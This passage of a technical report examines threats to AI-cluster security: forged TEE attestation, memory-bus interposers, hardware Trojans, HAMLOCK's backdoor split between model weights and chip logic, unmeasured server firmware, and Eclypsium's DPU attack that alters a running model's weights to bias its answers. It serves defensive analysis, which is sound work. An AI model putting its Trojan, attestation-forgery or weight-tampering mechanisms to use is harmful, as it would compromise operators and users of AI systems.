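s₂ = Sign(GPU key, n ‖ GPU's measurement).

The second report does not identify the virtual machine that is using the GPU. The researchers forged the first report and obtained the second from a genuine GPU in a different computer. This is Parno's cuckoo attack with a GPU in place of the TPM. The researchers tried the attack on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

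A company that checked such a pair of reports before releasing its model's weights could still be sending them to an ordinary, unprotected machine. The same problem would affect an inspector who used attestation to learn what an AI developer was running, because the developer owns the hardware and can attach any device to it.

Protecting the attestation keys would not be enough. In another test on SGX, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from Secret Network's software, without using the attestation keys, and so obtained the master key that all the network's validators share. In an AI cluster, an interposer on a memory module could expose data passing through the processor's memory, and perhaps the keys that protect the link to the GPU, but it could not reach weights stored inside a GPU package.

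### The vendors' answer

Intel considers memory interposer attacks outside the scope of its encryption and cites a 2021 document that describes this limit. It did not assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the affected DDR5 platforms and keeps the same position. AMD also places the attacks out of scope and promises no fix, both in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

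The companies disclosed the limit, but customers could easily miss it. Goodin (2025) points out in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the products come with assurances that data stays safe even if an intruder takes over the whole operating system. A reader could take this to mean that the data is also safe from the machine's owner.

Vendors sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released firmware to defend against another attack that needs physical access, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls this an extra layer of defense. Deterministic encryption is harder to correct because it is built into the processor, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change it. Some recent Xeons offer an integrity mode that Intel says gives additional protection against aliasing, but this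 mode cannot detect a passive tap because the tap alters nothing.

### Guarded buildings

Operators reply that attackers cannot reach the servers. Flashbots, which develops the blockchain system BuilderNet, said that TEE.fail attacked a laboratory copy of the system. The production system accepts only operators in vetted cloud data centers and checks their network addresses, so a forged report alone would not be enough for a machine to join.

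This is a reasonable defense against most attackers. The forum post describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and leave, and several people might notice. But the author stresses that the guards are then the only protection left, and that an insider might need just a few minutes. A government with legal power over the cloud provider might not need an interposer, because it could order the provider to cooperate in secret.

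Guards also cannot stop software-only attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that interferes with how an AMD processor routes memory traffic during startup. It lets a malicious host forge SEV-SNP reports without physical access, and it succeeded every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software-only attack, which extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's third-generation EPYC processors.

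### Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor

An ordinary attestation report does not contain the machine's location, so a customer cannot tell a server in a guarded data center from an identical one in an attacker's garage. There are two proposals for adding the location.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the processor's report with a second one from a TPM. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that the two reports describe the same virtual machine. The researchers built the system for TDX on Google Cloud and proved that, in their model, its guarantee about location holds even when the host's software is malicious. But they trust the data center's physical protection, arguing that a provider caught attacking its own customers would lose more than it gained.

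The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project with almost the same name, plans a public registry of processors and their locations. According to the forum post, human witnesses have to verify each processor, and the Alliance's planned, more automated levels were not yet running.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simpler method without a TPM. Every processor has a permanent chip ID, which appears in its report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organization that runs the server signs a certificate for this ID, and the verifier checks that

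chip ID in the attestation = chip ID in the organization's certificate.

Suppose an attacker extracts a key from a server at home and forges a report with it. The manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the home server's chip ID, which is not on the organization's list, so the verifier rejects the report. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. An organization can also revoke a machine without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements.

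Both proposals would stop the forgeries in the TEE.fail experiments if customers accepted only listed machines. They offer much less protection against an interposer fitted before delivery. Sakurai excludes supply-chain tampering and makes the organization responsible for its choice of suppliers.

Suppose a state intercepts a server, extracts its key, removes the interposer and sends the server on. The buyer finds nothing unusual and signs a certificate for the server's chip ID. The attacker can then forge reports from anywhere, and TEE Anchor would accept them because they carry a chip ID on the buyer's list. Proof of Cloud should be harder to defeat, because the attacker also needs a matching report from a TPM that the provider has certified. However, its proof concerns malicious software on the host, so the system's security is less certain once the processor's key has been stolen.

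Sakurai suggests resetting a server's attestation data when the server arrives. Intel's scheme suits this because its identifier changes with a reset, so forgeries under the old identity no longer match. TEE Anchor uses a different identifier, and Sakurai lists resettable ones as future work. With the current identifier, a key stolen before the reset might still match the certificate.

A reset does not help if the interposer stays in the server. The machine is in the guarded building and belongs to the organization, so both systems correctly confirm both facts. The setups for WireTap and TEE.fail would be hard to hide, since each needs a logic analyzer wired to the memory slot. Battering RAM's board is small and needs no further visits once installed, so an attacker who later gained control of the host's software could use it remotely. The published version works only with DDR4, and a new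 AI cluster would normally use DDR5. A state attacker would therefore have to develop a faster version of the board, or a tap small enough to leave inside the server.

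## Malicious logic inside genuine chips

An attacker who can alter the processor itself doesn't need to install anything in the memory slot, because a hardware Trojan in the processor can reach data before it is encrypted. Most published Trojans have two parts: a trigger circuit that waits for a rare event, such as a certain sequence of bytes, and a payload circuit that then does the damage, for example by switching off a memory check.

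Ordinary testing is unlikely to set off a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger needs one exact value of k bits, the probability that N random tests hit it is about

N / 2ᵏ.

With a 64-bit value, a billion tests per second for a whole year would have a 0.17% chance of success.

### Where the logic gets in

The company that designs a GPU buys some finished circuit blocks from other firms and uses other firms' software to turn the design into a physical layout. It sends the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. A packaging plant then joins the chips together. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) lists design, fabrication, packaging, testing and the assembly of the computer as opportunities for an attacker.

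| Stage | What an attacker could do | Would comparing the chip with its design file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design block | Hide a Trojan in the block | No: the design file contains it too |
| Design software | Insert a Trojan while producing the layout | No, if the reference file comes from the same software |
| Foundry, or the file transfer to it | Add or replace logic in the layout | Yes, in principle |
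| Packaging | Add a chip or substitute one | Only if the examined sample is an altered one |

In every row the chip still attests as genuine, because its key and certificate are real and firmware hashes do not describe transistors.

### A processor with a hidden mode

King and colleagues modified the Leon3, an open-source processor design with about 1.8 million logic gates. Their smaller Trojan has 959 gates. When it detects a chosen sequence of bytes, it lets any program read all of the machine's memory, including the operating system's. The attacker needs to run software on the machine but doesn't need special rights, so a paying customer can do this in a cloud data center.

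Their other Trojan has 1,341 gates, 0.08% of the design, and adds a hidden operating mode. The attacker sends the machine an unsolicited network packet containing a trigger. The operating system has to inspect the packet before discarding it, so the packet's bytes pass through the processor, which detects the trigger and loads the rest of the packet as secret firmware. This firmware then accepts the password "letmein" for any account. It stays in a reserved part of the processor's cache and is never written to the flash chip, so a root of trust that measures the flash cannot detect it.

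Stealing a file through the back door slowed other programs by 1.34%, compared with 1.32% when someone logged in with the real password and stole the same file. Keeping the hidden mode constantly active slowed them by 13%, which an operator might notice. The researchers ran the attack on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure, and did not fabricate a malicious processor.

### Changes below the level of wires

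*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) shows how to tamper with a chip without adding gates, by changing its dopants, the impurities that give each region of a transistor its electrical properties. An attacker who swaps the type of dopant in a few regions can make a circuit output a constant 1 without changing its wires or outlines.

Their main example was Intel's random number generator in the Ivy Bridge processors, which in simplified form calculates

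output = AES(k, c)

where AES is a standard cipher and k and c are random 128-bit numbers. The Trojan fixes all of k and all but n bits of c, so the output has only 2ⁿ possible values. With n = 32, or about 4.3 billion values, the output still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness. The chip's built-in self-test compares a checksum with a stored value, and an attacker can choose the constants so that the checksum still matches.

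If a chip used the altered generator to create its device secret, someone who knew the constants could try every possible secret until one produced the public key in the chip's certificate. They could then impersonate the chip during attestation without ever touching it.

Becker and colleagues also changed the power consumption of two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still calculated correctly, but its power use revealed the secret key. They worked from chip designs and did not report fabricating a chip.

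### An analog trigger

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, did fabricate their Trojan, inside an openly malicious test processor. A digital trigger needs many gates to recognize or count events. Theirs uses a capacitor, a component that stores charge, which takes a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire's signal changes. The capacitor also leaks. In a simplified model, it gains a charge Δ with each change and loses a share λ of its charge in every clock cycle. If the signal changes in a fraction f of cycles, the charge settles at about

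f·Δ / λ.

The attacker picks a wire whose switching frequency, f, is normally so low that the capacitor's charge never reaches the level that triggers the payload. A program that repeats an unusual instruction many times raises f and charges the capacitor, and the payload then gives the program full control of the processor. The charge leaks away when the program stops.

According to *A2*, such an attack can be as small as one gate, which fits in the empty space in most layouts. Checks of the processor's design code would miss the Trojan because the attacker adds it to the layout afterwards.

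### A back door split between weights and chip

Most back doors in neural networks are entirely in the weights. The network learns to misclassify any picture that contains, for example, a small red square, and scanning tools can often find traces of this. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, divided the job. They changed the weights of at most three neurons so that the square produces unusually large values there, but the network still classifies the picture correctly. A Trojan in the chip compares the exponents of those values, e₁, e₂ and e₃, with thresholds, and if

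e₁ > t₁ ∧ e₂ > t₂ ∧ e₃ > t₃

it adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

The one-neuron version worked on every triggered picture in four sets of test images. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* gives a success rate in the mid-90s for the version with several neurons. Without the malicious chip, the model put fewer than 1% of triggered pictures in the wrong class, so tools that scan the model alone found nothing. The extra circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area, but they raised power use by a few percent on one design. These figures come from design software for a 45-nanometer process, because the researchers did not fabricate the chip.

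The threat to a frontier cluster is less direct. The study covers custom chips for small devices and excludes GPUs. The attacker has to alter the weights as well as the chip, and on a chip that runs many models, the compiler also has to send the altered neurons to the infected circuits. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the trigger to also work in language models on such custom chips, and his group is working on this.

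| Trojan | Size | Trigger | Effect | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | 959 or 1,341 gates | Byte sequence or network packet | Access to all memory, or a secret password | Ran on an FPGA |
| Becker and colleagues | No added gates | None: always active | Guessable random numbers, or a leaking key | Design only |
| *A2* | As little as one gate | Repeated rare signal changes | Full control of the processor | Fabricated |
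| *HAMLOCK* | A few comparators | Pattern in the model's input | Attacker's choice of answer | Synthesized in software |

### The undocumented access of 2012

The nearest thing to a case outside the laboratory is the ProASIC3, a commercial FPGA that its maker also sold for military use. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported that the chip responded to undocumented commands on its debugging port, some of them protected by a secret key. They extracted the key by measuring the chip's power consumption very precisely, and said it opened a back door to configuration data that the maker had described as impossible to read back.

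Skorobogatov and Woods thought the chip's designer, Actel, had put the function there deliberately. They had not blamed China, though some early news reports did. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that the function was an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis. According to the company, it was disabled in all shipped devices, nobody could access it on a customer's chip without that customer's passcode, and a stricter security setting blocked it completely. The security researcher Robert Graham also thought a leftover debugging feature was the most likely explanation, since chipmakers commonly leave such functions in their products.

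The two sides disagreed mainly about intent, which nobody can determine by examining a circuit. Amgain and colleagues list military-grade FPGAs among "documented silicon backdoors", which treats one side of the dispute as settled. The case is good evidence that a chip can contain powerful functions its buyers don't know about, but not that a state put them there.

The owner is exposed whatever the function was meant for, because an intruder with the key can use it. Attestation would not help much, since a report shows an open debug port only if the designers chose to include that port's status. Skorobogatov and Woods found the commands because the port responded when they probed it. Such probing would not expose a Trojan that stays inactive until it receives a long secret trigger.

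### Comparing a chip with its design file

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the best public test of whether inspectors can find a Trojan by looking. It used four real chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer processes, where a smaller number means a newer and denser process. Together the chips contained 3.4 million cells, the standard building blocks of digital logic.

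Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team altered the chips' design files because the researchers could not alter finished chips. The team made ten changes per chip, and a second team had to find them without knowing what or where they were. The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the design file.

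The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. It detected all 16 changes that imitated extra logic in an area the file showed as empty filler. Replaced cells were harder to detect, particularly on the densest chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues later analyzed the same images with a better method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). Their method locates each cell's vias, the tiny vertical contacts that show up as bright dots, and checks whether another type of cell fits the dots better than the expected one.

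| Process | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer method did badly on false alarms at 65 nanometers because it mistook bright flaws in those images for vias.

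Finding every replaced cell sounds reassuring, but the original team had picked its replacements at random. A skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by

similarity = matching vias / all vias.

Two cells with a score of 1 cannot be told apart by their vias. The researchers found five such pairs in the 28-nanometer library, one each at 90 and 40 nanometers, and none at 65. Nearly all consist of a cell and its logical opposite, such as one that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. Sharper images would not help, because both cells are designed with the same pattern of vias.

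To show the danger, researchers took the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and replaced two cells in the 28-nanometer version and three in the 65-nanometer version. The circuit that checks a program's privileges then always granted permission, which could also let software bypass secure boot. They did not fabricate this design, and an operator would notice the fault as soon as an ordinary program was allowed to do something forbidden. A stealthier version would need a trigger, which would mean altering more cells.

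Before the chip is manufactured, the designer can exclude the nine cell types in the look-alike pairs, which increased the area of the 28-nanometer design by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to a GPU

A buyer would first need the GPU's design file, which is among its designer's most valuable secrets. The designer could do the comparison instead, but that would not protect the buyer from a dishonest designer or from a Trojan already in the file.

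The inspection also destroys the chip, so it can only ever clear a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contain a Trojan and inspectors examine s of them perfectly, then

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ.

A foundry that alters a mask, the stencil for printing one layer of a chip, puts the Trojan in every chip made with that mask, so inspectors need to sample only one. But if someone substitutes 10 chips in a batch of 100,000 during packaging, inspectors who destroy 100 chips from the batch have only about a 1% chance of finding a substitute.

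Chip size is another obstacle. Photographing the 28-nanometer chip, with an area of just under 1 square millimeter, took about 36 hours. An Nvidia H100 GPU measures about 814 square millimeters, so one microscope would need roughly three and a half years at the same speed. Several laboratories could each photograph part of the area on an identical chip, but the H100's features are much smaller and need more detailed pictures, which would take longer. At the false-alarm rate in Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometer test, a chip with a billion cells would also produce about 245,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one.

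Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart on more advanced processes, though their evidence comes from only four libraries, the newest of which is many years behind a current GPU. They note that non-destructive alternatives either need a particle accelerator as an X-ray source or produce images that are too coarse. Special microscopy can reveal dopant changes like those of Becker and colleagues, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive. Power and impedance measurements leave the chip intact but need a trustworthy chip for comparison.

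### Would a state bother?

There are good reasons to doubt that genuine chips contain malicious logic in practice. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had found a real hardware Trojan and that all examples came from universities. In 2025, Amgain and colleagues acknowledged that the field still lacked widespread reports of incidents with AI accelerators. However, few chips are examined closely enough to reveal a Trojan, so the absence of discoveries is weaker evidence than it would be for an implant on a circuit board.

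A chip takes years to get from design to data center, so the attacker also has to commit to a Trojan long before knowing what software the target will run. King and colleagues' hidden mode partly solves this by letting the attacker supply new instructions later. The attacker still has to get a packet or a program to the processor, which is difficult in a cluster with no route to the internet.

The attacker also needs inside knowledge. Becker and colleagues thought the main obstacle in practice would probably be understanding the design and the factory's test procedure. Few people have such knowledge, so investigators would have a short list of suspects. Dorschel and colleagues argue that a single person with access to the layout files could replace cells, and the rest of the factory would unknowingly build the altered design. That person might be a foundry employee or an outsider who had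 broken into the file server.

The risk of discovery is probably the strongest deterrent. A Trojan in the mask goes into every customer's chips, possibly including those of the attacker's own government, and nobody can remove it afterwards. Finding it in one chip would expose it in all of them, and could ruin a foundry on which the attacker's country depends. An attacker can reduce this risk by making the change look like a design error or a test function, and the argument over the ProASIC3 suggests that experts might never agree on whether such a change was malicious.

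A state that wants the weights of one model therefore has easier options, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting a firmware flaw. A Trojan makes more sense for a state that wants access to most AI clusters for many years. Frontier developers buy from a handful of chip designers, who rely largely on one foundry, so an attacker would not have to guess which chip a future target will use. The CIA and the BND were similarly patient with Crypto AG, an encryption company they secretly owned and used for decades to spy on other governments.

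### Silicon interposers that police other chips

A designer can limit what a Trojan can do instead of trying to find it. Many large processors now consist of smaller chips, called chiplets, joined inside the package by a silicon layer called an interposer. The interposer often contains only wires. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding logic to it and having a trusted domestic factory make it. This is realistic because the factory can use an old process, such as 65 or 90 nanometers, while the chiplets come from the most advanced foundry available.

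All traffic between chiplets has to cross this layer, where monitors check each memory request against a list of rules:

allow ⇔ some rule permits this chiplet, this address and this operation.

The monitors block everything else. A malicious chiplet cannot impersonate another, because the silicon interposer assigns each request an identity based on where it arrived. Other checkers inspect the messages that keep the chiplets' caches consistent, since a Trojan could otherwise forge them to overwrite memory it is not authorized to change. The researchers report an average performance loss of about 4% for a 64-core processor design. Their paper reviews their own group's earlier work, so the figure lacks independent confirmation.

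The design could also hide the wiring between chiplets from the foundry that makes the chiplets, so the foundry would have more trouble working out where a Trojan would be useful. The silicon interposer is easier to inspect with a microscope than the chiplets on top of it because it is made with an older process.

However, the monitors can only enforce permissions. A GPU's computing chiplet must read the model's weights, so a Trojan there could copy them into any memory the chiplet is allowed to write to. A weakened random number generator would not violate any permissions either. Williams and colleagues designed the scheme for a future market in which one package combines chiplets from many suppliers. They note that in nearly all of today's products, one company designs the chiplets and another manufactures them. A cluster owner cannot add a trusted layer to a finished GPU, so the GPU's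 designer would have to adopt the idea and find a second factory that its customers trust.

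## Controllers and firmware that deployed GPU servers do not measure

Changing firmware is easier than hiding a Trojan inside a GPU, which requires access to the chip's design or its factory. A GPU server contains dozens of small controllers with reprogrammable firmware, and attestation can detect a change only if a trusted chip measures that firmware and a verifier requests the result.

### The programmable parts of a DGX B200

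The DGX B200 is a complete server from NVIDIA. Its eight GPUs sit on a board that other manufacturers build into their own servers under the name HGX. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists 25 entries with their own version numbers, though some are alternatives, such as drives from different makers. The list names eight suppliers besides NVIDIA.

A retimer is a chip that restores a PCIe signal weakened by travelling across the board. Programmable logic chips handle jobs such as switching parts on in the right order. The GPU tray has its own management controller, which does for the GPUs roughly what the BMC does for the rest of the server. NVIDIA also adds security chips, called external roots of trust, for the BMC and for the main processors' boot firmware.

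An earlier list, NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.5*, includes network cards, a PCIe switch on the GPU tray and a BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. Larger systems have more firmware. For the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in one rack, NVIDIA lists firmware versions for the power supplies, the controller that manages them and the switches between GPUs, which have their own BMCs.

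The B200 guide gives versions and update times but does not cover signatures or measurements, so the table combines these lists with other public documentation and common industry practice. "Not stated" means the firmware guides do not address the question. Some of these parts may have protections that their makers describe only to customers.

| Part | Firmware signed? | Measured? | Reported to an outside verifier? |
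|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Main processors' boot firmware | Usually | Yes, in the TPM | Yes, on request |
| BMC and GPU tray controller | Update packages are signed on the GB200 | Probably, by the external root of trust | Not stated |
| DPU | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request |
| NVIDIA network cards | Yes, on recent models | Yes, on recent models | Yes, on request |
| PCIe switches | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
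| Retimers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Programmable logic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Power supplies and their controllers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fan controllers | No separate entry in the lists | Not stated | Not stated |
| Drives | Usually, on recent data-center models | Some models | Not stated for the models listed |
| Optical modules | No entry in the lists | Not stated | Not stated |

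The GPU's attestation report is the most detailed. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), this signed report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU also derives its attestation key partly from its firmware measurements, much as a DICE device does.

The BMC's entry is less certain. NVIDIA lists BMC packages for the GB200 with "prod-signed" in their file names. A signature protects the update, but it does not show that the BMC checks its firmware again each time it starts, or that a customer can obtain the hash.

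The parts with no stated protection are in places useful to an attacker. All the traffic between a processor and a GPU may pass through a retimer or PCIe switch, and an optical module handles everything on its network link. A malicious power controller could shut a server down or perhaps cause wrong calculations by lowering a chip's voltage. How much an attacker could do depends on the part. For example, a retimer's firmware may only adjust the signal and have no way to store or send data.

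### A version number is not a measurement

Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*, written for a newer rack of the same kind, tells administrators to update the network cards, DPU and drives from the server's operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* also allows updates from the operating system, as well as through the BMC. An intruder with administrator rights could use the same tools to send altered firmware to a part. A part that doesn't check signatures properly will accept it.

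Lenovo instructs administrators to read back the version number after an update. This detects a failed update but not a malicious one, because the firmware itself reports the number and can report a false one.

A rootkit found on HP servers exploited this weakness. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware in the firmware of iLO, HP's BMC. The attackers had used it to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly. When an administrator tried to install clean firmware, the rootkit blocked the update but displayed false progress and the new version number. Hashing the flash chip's contents with an external device would have revealed the rootkit. The infected controllers were of a generation that predates HPE's secure boot, so the same method should be harder to use on a current server.

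Hard drives have also carried implants. In February 2015 Kaspersky reported that a hacking group it called the Equation Group had a tool for rewriting the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen brands. The altered firmware survived erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and could store data in a hidden area. Kaspersky found the tool on very few computers, which suggests that the attackers saved it for valuable targets. Kaspersky did not name a country, but many researchers have linked the group to the NSA, whose leaked catalog also lists malicious firmware for hard drives.

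These two finds are better evidence of real use than the laboratory implants, because investigators recovered the malicious code. Neither involved an AI server, and both exploited parts with weak or no checks. They also show that a firmware attack doesn't require anyone to touch the machine.

### Flaws in genuine BMC firmware

Signed firmware can still be dangerous if it contains bugs. Without access to the source code, NVIDIA's security team analyzed a BMC firmware package that many data-center servers use. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in the package and nine working exploits.

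Several of the flaws would be unusual in a modern desktop program. The BMC compared a login name with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch, so an attacker could tell from the response time how much of a guess was right. It encrypted user passwords but stored the keys next to them. Another flaw let an attacker run code during login without a valid password, and the firmware lacked the standard defenses that make such an error hard to exploit.

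The team then used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the server's startup settings and get into the host's operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on this machine, but the BMC could also write directly to the host's SPI flash, and the team confirmed that the BMC could use this access to turn Secure Boot off.

Attestation might detect that last step, because register 7 of the server's TPM records the Secure Boot policy. It would not detect the flaws that gave the team control of the BMC, because the vulnerable firmware was the manufacturer's official version and its hash would match the known-good value. Code that an attacker injects into a running BMC also does not change a hash taken at startup. American Megatrends (AMI), which makes the firmware, has since patched it.

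The signature check can have flaws of its own. In September 2025 Binarly, a company that specializes in firmware security, disclosed two ways to get altered firmware past the check on Supermicro BMCs. An update file contained a table listing which of its regions the signature covered, and the BMC relied on that table:

accept ⇔ the signature matches Hash(the regions that the file's own table lists).

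An attacker could put untouched copies of the genuine regions elsewhere in the file and point the table to them. The BMC would verify the copies, then run the altered regions in their original locations. The attack required administrator access to the BMC, but it gave the attacker a foothold that could survive a change of passwords or operating system. One of Binarly's methods defeated Supermicro's January 2025 fix for a flaw that NVIDIA's researchers had reported. Binarly said the other method could also bypass the BMC's root of trust. A measurement based on the same table would miss the alteration, as the signature check did, but an independent hash of the whole flash chip would not.

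Boot firmware can have flaws of this kind too. *Критическая 9,5-балльная уязвимость в UEFI ставит под удар большинство серверов планеты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that researchers from Anthropic and Google found one in EDK II, the open-source base of most servers' boot firmware. The flaw is in how EDK II handles messages when a server starts over a network. An attacker on the local network could send an overlong message and run code before Secure Boot takes effect. The attacker would need to know the firmware's exact memory layout, and servers that start from their own disks are safe. AMI published a fix before the disclosure planned for January 2027, so attackers can study the flaw while operators are still installing the update.

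Long lists of firmware make such flaws hard to avoid. Suppose each of 25 firmware images has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, independently of the others. The chance that a server has at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁵ ≈ 72%.

The 5% is only an illustration, but a cluster's servers are nearly identical, so a flaw in one is usually present in all of them.

### Eclypsium's attack through a DPU

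On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on changing a model's answers by tampering with the server it runs on. Scripps News reported that the researchers remotely altered a running model's weights on an NVIDIA platform. The altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a chatbot told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital.

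The DPU makes this possible because it connects to the server over PCIe and can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without involving the main processors. Someone who controls the DPU can find the model in memory and change it. According to the researchers, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

An operator may have verified the weights before loading them, but the DPU changes them afterwards. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). The change can be less obvious than bad medical advice, as in the report's example of a model that becomes more likely to write insecure code (quoted in Geller, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, 2026).

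The attacker generally needs network access to the DPU or BMC, and then a way to take it over. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a conference talk by Lyakhov and Michael on Eclypsium's research, describes one way. They bypassed Secure Boot on a BlueField-3 and installed what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system. From there they attacked the host's memory. They do not say in their abstract whether the DPU's measurements would have revealed the bootkit. The measurements might have, because a flaw in secure boot does not necessarily affect measurement.

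The attack also works only if certain protections on the server are off. Scripps News does not name them, but NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The usual protection of this kind is an IOMMU, a unit in the processor that restricts the memory each device can reach. A TEE should also help, since the DPU is outside its trusted boundary.

These protections help only if operators switch them on. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a news article on a different attack, which corrupts a GPU's memory to take over the host. That attack also requires a disabled IOMMU, which the article describes as the default in BIOS settings. However, an operating system can impose its own rules, and cloud companies that rent out virtual machines normally need an IOMMU to separate customers. There are no public figures on how many AI clusters run without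 one. A verifier could perhaps check using register 1 of the TPM, which covers the host's configuration, but only if the firmware includes the IOMMU setting in what it measures.

NVIDIA said it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing that the industry didn't already know. That is fair to say of the method, but not of its use against a model. Synacktiv had already used DMA from a BMC to change a running Linux system. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, considered the attacks essentially the same as other DMA attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology called the route "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure".

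Both companies have an interest in how people read the result. Eclypsium sells a product for verifying AI servers, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's program for start-ups. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) describes NVIDIA as Eclypsium's partner in the demonstration. NVIDIA promotes BlueField DPUs as a way to protect AI data centers. The outside reviews and the earlier DMA work make the central result believable. They do not show that the attack would work on a well-configured frontier cluster, because it depends on the operator having left the protections off.

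### What wider SPDM support would fix

The weaknesses above come from three different gaps, and better support for SPDM, the common attestation protocol, would help with some more than others.

| Gap | Examples | Would wider SPDM support close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that cannot attest | Possibly retimers, programmable logic, power supplies and optical modules | Largely, if the part also gets a sound root of trust |
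| Parts that can attest but nobody asks | DPUs and network cards in many deployments | No: the operator has to ask and check the answer |
| Signed firmware with flaws | BMC firmware from AMI and Supermicro, the EDK II network code | No, though it can help find machines without the patch |

Adding attestation to a part requires a key and a root of trust as well as new software, and the manufacturer has to publish the correct hashes. This adds cost to parts such as power supplies and optical modules, which buyers choose largely on price. A cheaper option is to have the BMC read and hash a simple part's firmware, but the result is reliable only if the BMC is trustworthy and the part returns its true contents. Even with full SPDM support, a part's attestation would be wrong if an implant on its flash bus changed the code after measurement, or if someone else had a copy of its key.

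Many components already support attestation, but verifiers often ignore them. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that releases a disk's encryption key only after a machine passes attestation. Its evidence is a signed message containing Intel TDX measurements, the GPU's report and some otherwise unsigned details of the machine. The attestation tests for *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for confidential AI, also used a TDX report and the GPU's measurements. The firmware measured in a TDX report belongs to the protected virtual machine, not the server board, so a clean result gives no information about the BMC or the DPU.

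Designers of confidential computing systems leave these controllers unmeasured because they treat everything outside the processor and GPU as hostile and encrypt the data that passes through it, so they don't need to know what firmware a network card runs. This reasoning is sound as long as nobody breaks the encryption or obtains the processor's keys. It doesn't apply to a cluster that runs without a TEE, where a DPU or PCIe switch may handle unencrypted data. Encryption also doesn't prevent a malicious controller from shutting machines down.

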